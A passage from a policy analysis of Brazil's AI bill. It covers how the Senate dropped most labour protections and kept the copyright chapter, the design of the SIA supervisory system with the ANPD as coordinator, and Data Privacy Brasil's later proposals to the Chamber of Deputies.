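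Gomes's own report is less direct. It says he partially accepted an amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas to delete the labour protections and four by Senator Mecias de Jesus to strengthen them. The only resulting change it describes is a new guideline on training programmes. One of Jesus's amendments would have guaranteed human review of algorithmic decisions that affect workers' rights. Another would have protected people who help produce AI systems, including data labellers and content moderators, a group Zanatta had asked senators in June to consider. Gomes listed seventeen main improvements in the new text, none of which mentions workers.

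Senator Marcos Rogério argued more openly against labour protections in December, when he proposed an amendment to delete those that remained. He said they created "excessive bureaucracy" and could hinder the adoption of AI. Consulting staff about each assessment would take time, but they are the most likely to know, for example, that a scheduling system leaves them too little rest between shifts. Gomes rejected the amendment.

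The surviving rules mostly give instructions to public bodies. The AI regulators must work with the Ministry of Labour on guidelines to reduce harms such as job losses, improve health and safety, support collective bargaining and encourage training. Individual workers can't do much with these rules until the guidelines exist. The most useful protection left is probably that the bill lists hiring and worker management as high-risk, which gives workers the right to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review. Lucas's amendment would also have removed these uses from the list.

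Data Privacy Brasil still backed the text. It judged the loss of the labour rules against the constitutional protection of workers from automation, but thought the text as a whole sought a balance between innovation and rights. Defeating the bill could also have meant losing the general rights, the copyright chapter and public supervision. The group's support was sensible, but it also meant that Gomes could drop the labour rules without losing that support.

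### Copyright and the artists

Creators did much better than workers, although the 2023 bill had given them little. Article 42 let research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine protected works for AI. It also allowed other analytical uses if the developer had lawful access, didn't show the works to the public and didn't unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. Pacheco's explanatory statement described data as a common good that should circulate to train machines. The Commission of Jurists had drafted this text, so Bioni's seat there doesn't explain the later copyright chapter.

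Under the Senate's text, developers must publish a summary of the protected works they use, subject to trade secrets, and pay for using them. Rights holders can negotiate collectively, and the amount should take account of the developer's size and the effects on competition. Only rights holders resident in Brazil can claim payment. Research organisations, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions are exempt if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need. News organisations are no longer exempt. Speaking for the government in June, João Brant had argued that news organisations supply much of the raw material for generative AI and that the bill should recognise this.

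Article 64 also lets rights holders prohibit the use of their works to develop AI wherever the research exception doesn't apply, according to a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados. Zanatta and Rielli describe a narrower right, limited to uses that go against the creator's interests. If a rights holder prohibits the use after training, the developer remains liable for any damage.

Rogério justified his failed attempt to delete the chapter by saying that the subject was complex and needed detailed analysis. On 2 December, Senator Mecias de Jesus (2024) proposed deleting the article on payment, which remained in the bill, and permitting wider use of protected works. He said this would encourage investment and innovation. In another amendment two days later, Jesus (2024) proposed that creators refuse the use of their works one by one and by automated means.

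By the time Data Privacy Brasil defended the chapter on 3 December, the creative sector had been campaigning for months. It had sent senators a letter asking for creators' rights in the bill, and Gomes had received its suggestions, according to Pro-Música Brasil's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024). In June, Gomes told the Senate that he was committed to finding a solution on copyright. He quoted an artist who wanted AI to wash her dishes so that she could make art, rather than the reverse. Later that year the singer Marisa Monte called for clear rules, and the signatories of the artists' letter to senators included Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, Milton Nascimento and the actress Fernanda Torres.

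The campaign is the more likely explanation for the chapter's survival, because Gomes spoke publicly about its concerns and it began well before the group's statement. The government also wanted copyright protection. The group's May 2023 statement, by contrast, had praised the bill without mentioning copyright.

The Chamber could still delete the chapter. *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), a legal opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), discussed that possibility in July 2026. In September 2025, the Culture Ministry's copyright secretary argued in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados that dropping the chapter would burden companies and users. Existing law requires prior authorisation for some uses, so developers may find it easier to respect refusals than to ask everyone for permission first.

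### Requests to the Chamber in 2025

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (September 2025) proposed adding to Article 5 a right to object to the use of one's personal data to build databases and train AI systems, similar to the right creators had won. Companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun to train on their users' data by default, relying on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The data protection law already contains a right to object, but the group said that it rarely worked in practice and that the data protection authority (ANPD) had been unable to deal with so many companies at once.

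A musician could use Article 64 to keep a song out of a training set, but someone whose browsing history ended up in one would have no equivalent right in the AI bill. In June 2024, Zanatta warned senators about a related problem, the use of children's images in training data. The proposed wording doesn't specify how a developer would find one person's data in a huge dataset, or what should happen to a model already trained on it.

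Data Privacy Brasil also wanted the bill to define "vulnerable group", a term it uses often but doesn't define. The organisation's proposed definition covers people whom AI is more likely to harm because of factors such as age, disability, ethnicity or economic situation. It asked that AI systems for national defence, which the bill exempts, still respect due process and the law's principles. It also called for compulsory labels on content modified by AI and for public programmes to teach people to recognise manipulated material.

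A month earlier, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) had asked for a related change to Article 5. The Senate's text requires systems intended for vulnerable groups to be transparent and use simple language, and the coalition wanted this requirement to cover every system that affects those groups. For example, many elderly people depend on the decisions of a system that screens benefit claims, though it may not be designed for them.

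## The supervisory authority

The 2023 bill left the government to designate a "competent authority" later to enforce it, which could have been an existing agency or a new one. Brazil already had regulators for telecommunications (Anatel), health products (Anvisa), electricity (Aneel), aviation (Anac) and banking (the Central Bank). Much of the argument in 2024 was therefore about whether an AI regulator should stand above them.

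### Polycentric regulation

Data Privacy Brasil wanted a general law whose common rules each sector's regulator would apply in its own field. Bioni and colleagues argued in 2023 that sector rules alone were not enough, because AI keeps causing harm across sectors. They also argued that someone still had to adapt the general rules to each sector. For instance, a duty to explain decisions will mean something different for a bank that refuses a loan than for a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool.

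Zanatta called this "polycentric" regulation, in which several bodies hold power over the same subject and coordinate with one another. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he told senators on 11 June 2024 that the group had proposed it at public hearings in 2022 and that the new system of regulators, the SIA, reflected those proposals.

### Who does what in the SIA

Article 45 of the Senate's text authorises the government to set up the SIA and names its four parts: the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator, the sector agencies, a Permanent Council for Regulatory Cooperation on AI (CRIA), and a Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA). The government decides which agencies join. According to Zanatta and Rielli, CRIA produces guidelines and gives the regulators a permanent forum.

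The ANPD makes the general rules. Together with the other members, it issues binding rules on what companies must publish about their AI systems, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. The sector agencies write specific rules for their own fields and must respect the general ones. They also receive the impact assessments, and they have precedence on technical questions when the regulators update the high-risk list.

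Each agency inspects and punishes within the field the law already gives it. The ANPD is the "residual regulator", with full powers over economic activities that have no regulator of their own. It can also audit high-risk systems or order an audit, and investigate them jointly with the sector agencies. An agency that finds a possible competition problem must immediately tell Cade, the competition authority. Cade can order developers to open the training data of high-risk systems.

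Under these rules, the maker of a diagnostic tool would answer mainly to Anvisa, and a bank to the Central Bank. A firm that sells a CV-ranking tool would probably answer to the ANPD, because no sector agency covers recruitment. The ANPD also keeps its powers under the data protection law, so if a hospital's diagnostic tool misused patient records, both Anvisa and the ANPD could act on the same facts.

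### The ANPD's campaign

The ANPD had been asking for the leading role since 2023. It published a preliminary analysis of the bill that July and a technical note in October. According to *ANPD's Compiled Technical Notes In 2023* (Allevato, 2024), the October note called the ANPD the ideal central authority. It proposed a model in which the ANPD would regulate, the executive would set policy for developing AI, sector agencies would work in coordination with the ANPD, and an advisory council would give the public a part in decisions.

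In May 2024 the ANPD sent the Senate detailed amendments to Gomes's text of 24 April. In *PL 2338* (2024), ANPD staff wrote that their first analysis had laid the basis for a "hybrid" system and that Gomes's text converged with it. The April text already combined sector agencies such as Anatel and the Central Bank with a coordinating authority, but still left the choice of coordinator to the government.

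The ANPD wanted a much stronger coordinator than the Senate eventually created. It asked that only the coordinator apply the new law's penalties, that its powers over AI systems prevail over those of other public bodies, and that it have the final administrative say on what the law meant. Otherwise, it argued, people's rights could vary by sector. It also wanted to drop the distinction between the coordinator's "full" powers in unregulated sectors and its lesser powers elsewhere, because companies would struggle to tell which applied. The ANPD was arguing for its own powers, but its point about uneven rights is a good one. A person rejected by an insurer's algorithm shouldn't get a worse explanation than one rejected by a bank's because two agencies interpret the same article differently.

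The Senate gave the ANPD the coordinator's role but made none of these changes.

### What business wanted

Twenty-four business associations from more than ten sectors wrote to the Senate committee (CTIA) on 3 May 2024. In their letter, Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), they welcomed the larger role that the April text gave sector regulators but objected to putting one authority above them. They wanted the SIA to be a collegiate body in which no agency outranked another, and asked the senators to delete the articles on the central authority's powers. They also opposed new penalties, arguing that consumer, data protection and internet law already punished misconduct and that a company might be penalized twice for the same act.

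Rony Vainzof, who signed that letter as the forum's executive secretary, argued the case in the Senate in June as a consultant to Fecomercio-SP, the São Paulo commerce federation. He cited the example of the United Kingdom, where existing regulators apply five common principles under the laws they already enforce. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, also doubted that Brazil needed a dedicated authority. She pointed to the ANPD's difficulties in doing its existing job and proposed an executive secretariat that would rotate among the SIA's members.

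Neither proposal deals well with activities that have no regulator. Data protection law would still cover much of what a CV-ranking tool does, but nobody would clearly be responsible for enforcing the AI law's own duties, such as the impact assessment. Marcos Barbosa Pinto of the Finance Ministry defended the mixed design, arguing that AI requires specialised technical knowledge while its harms occur in particular sectors, which the existing agencies know best. The federal prosecutor Marcos Antônio da Silva Costa also liked the combination, but warned that without a clear coordination procedure, companies could face two sets of rules on the same point.

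Data Privacy Brasil wanted strong sector agencies too, but as enforcers of a demanding general law.

### When the central authority disappeared

The SIA was in the bill by 24 April 2024, before the June or July date that Zanatta and Rielli give for the end of the central regulator. The ANPD was already quoting the system's articles from the 24 April text, and the Fórum Empresarial letter, written nine days after that text, discusses the SIA by name.

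After April, though, the text did move towards business and away from the ANPD on penalties. In the April text the competent authority applied the law's penalties, and in the Senate's final text the sector agencies can punish as well. By 11 June Kaufman was praising the latest version for giving the agencies the leading role, and Vainzof thought it had improved on penalties, though not enough. So the June text probably weakened a coordinator that had already lost its monopoly in April, and Zanatta and Rielli may have had this later change in mind.

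The earlier date matters for Zanatta's claim. The group made its proposals in 2022, while the Commission of Jurists was at work, but the Commission's bill still left the authority to be named later. The SIA appeared in April 2024, more than nine months after the ANPD began arguing publicly for a hybrid system. The ANPD's four-part model is also closer to the SIA than the general idea of polycentric regulation is, because it already included a lead authority, coordinated sector agencies and an advisory body.

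Zanatta was right that the SIA resembles what the group had asked for, and he may have meant only that. There is little evidence that the group caused the resemblance. The ANPD traced the design to its own analysis, while Zanatta traced it to the group's proposals. A rapporteur who wanted to please the existing agencies could have arrived at it without relying on either.

### Experts and civil society

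Zanatta also supported an expert panel that would advise the SIA but not make decisions. He had recently discussed the Global Digital Compact with diplomats at the United Nations, where the idea of expert panels on AI was gaining support, and he thought a Brazilian panel could work with a global one.

The June text mentioned such a committee only as a possibility. Costa and Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network of observatories on public security, wanted the law to make it a member of the SIA, and the final text does. However, three speakers had supported the idea on the same day, and Costa and Nunes had asked for the change more directly than Zanatta.

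Article 54 creates a committee, CECIA, to "guide and supervise" the responsible development of AI in technical and scientific matters. It leaves everything else to later regulation, including the committee's membership and funding. CECIA will find it hard to supervise anyone because it can't demand documents or call hearings.

The group got less for civil society. In 2023 Bioni and colleagues criticised the bill for lacking institutions shared between government, business, academia and civil society, like those that Brazil's internet and data protection laws had produced. In June 2024 Zanatta asked senators to listen to researchers in civil society organisations as well as to companies and their computer scientists. Costa suggested a national council like those for health and the environment, and Ana Paula Bialer, a digital rights lawyer, wanted a forum in which the different sectors could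 meet. Zanatta and Rielli report that the Senate's text allows CRIA to collaborate with civil society through technical cooperation agreements. This is much weaker than a seat, because an agreement depends on the regulators wanting one.

### Proposals since the Senate's vote

By September 2025 Data Privacy Brasil was less satisfied with the SIA. In its submission to the Chamber, it wrote that the powers of the ANPD and the sector agencies conflicted, and that the agencies might produce many contradictory rules. It proposed that the agencies write specific rules only based on parameters the ANPD had already set. The ANPD would have priority in opening investigations, could invite the agencies to take part, and could overrule their decisions about which systems are high-risk.

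The submission also gives the ANPD the final administrative say on interpreting the law, in the same words the ANPD used in May 2024. Both said they were following the data protection law, so the group may not have copied the authority. But the wording puts the group closer to the ANPD's old position than Zanatta's praise of the SIA in 2024 would suggest. The group still differed from the ANPD on penalties, leaving the sector agencies' powers unchanged.

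| Power | Text of 24 April 2024 | ANPD request, May 2024 | Senate's text | Data Privacy Brasil request, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Authority chosen by the government | Independent authority, with the ANPD as candidate | ANPD | ANPD |
| Specific sector rules | Agencies, after a non-binding opinion from the coordinator | Agencies or coordinator, each consulting the other | Agencies, within the general rules | Agencies, once the ANPD has set parameters |
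| Penalties | Coordinator | Coordinator alone | Agencies in their fields, ANPD elsewhere | No change |
| Final interpretation | Not assigned | Coordinator | Not assigned | ANPD |

The group hadn't necessarily changed its mind, since a polycentric system needs some way to settle conflicts. But an agency that must wait for the ANPD before it can write a rule has little independence. If the ANPD were slow, Anvisa could be unable to regulate a dangerous diagnostic product under the AI law. The proposed wording also keeps the agencies' precedence on technical questions in Article 16 while letting the ANPD revise their classifications, so the two could still disagree about who decides.

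The group also wanted Cade, the competition authority, to join the SIA, and noted in its submission that Cade had asked for membership itself. The Senate's text doesn't explain how Cade and the other regulators would share data or coordinate inspections. Under the group's proposal, any of the regulators could ask for a joint investigation, which would go ahead if the others agreed. They could inspect training data remotely, provided that the access was necessary, limited and secure.

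For CECIA, the group proposed a clearly advisory role and a balanced membership from government, business, the scientific community and civil society, with attention to regional, gender and racial diversity. The committee could hold public hearings and would regularly send recommendations to the regulators. The ANPD would provide the committee's staff and budget, which would solve the funding problem but make the committee depend on the authority it is supposed to advise.

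The government has since proposed a separate bill on the governance of AI, PL 6.237/2025. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that create executive bodies, which probably explains both this bill and why the Senate's text only "authorises" the government to set up the SIA. The Senate conceived CRIA as a council for cooperation between regulators, but in the new bill the name stands for Committee for Regulation and Innovation in AI.

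The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together several sectors of society, has offered to join the renamed CRIA. This could give civil society an indirect place in the system. In a technical note of March 2026, the committee supported the bill's "polycentric and decentralised" design, with the ANPD as coordinator, and did not ask for the stronger central authority that Data Privacy Brasil wanted. Its proposals would, however, give all the regulators more work. The preliminary assessment would become compulsory again, and the sector agency or the ANPD would decide when a simplified version was enough. CGI.br also asked the Chamber to delete Article 77 so that the regulators could deal with AI that moderates online content, which Gomes had removed from their remit in December 2024.
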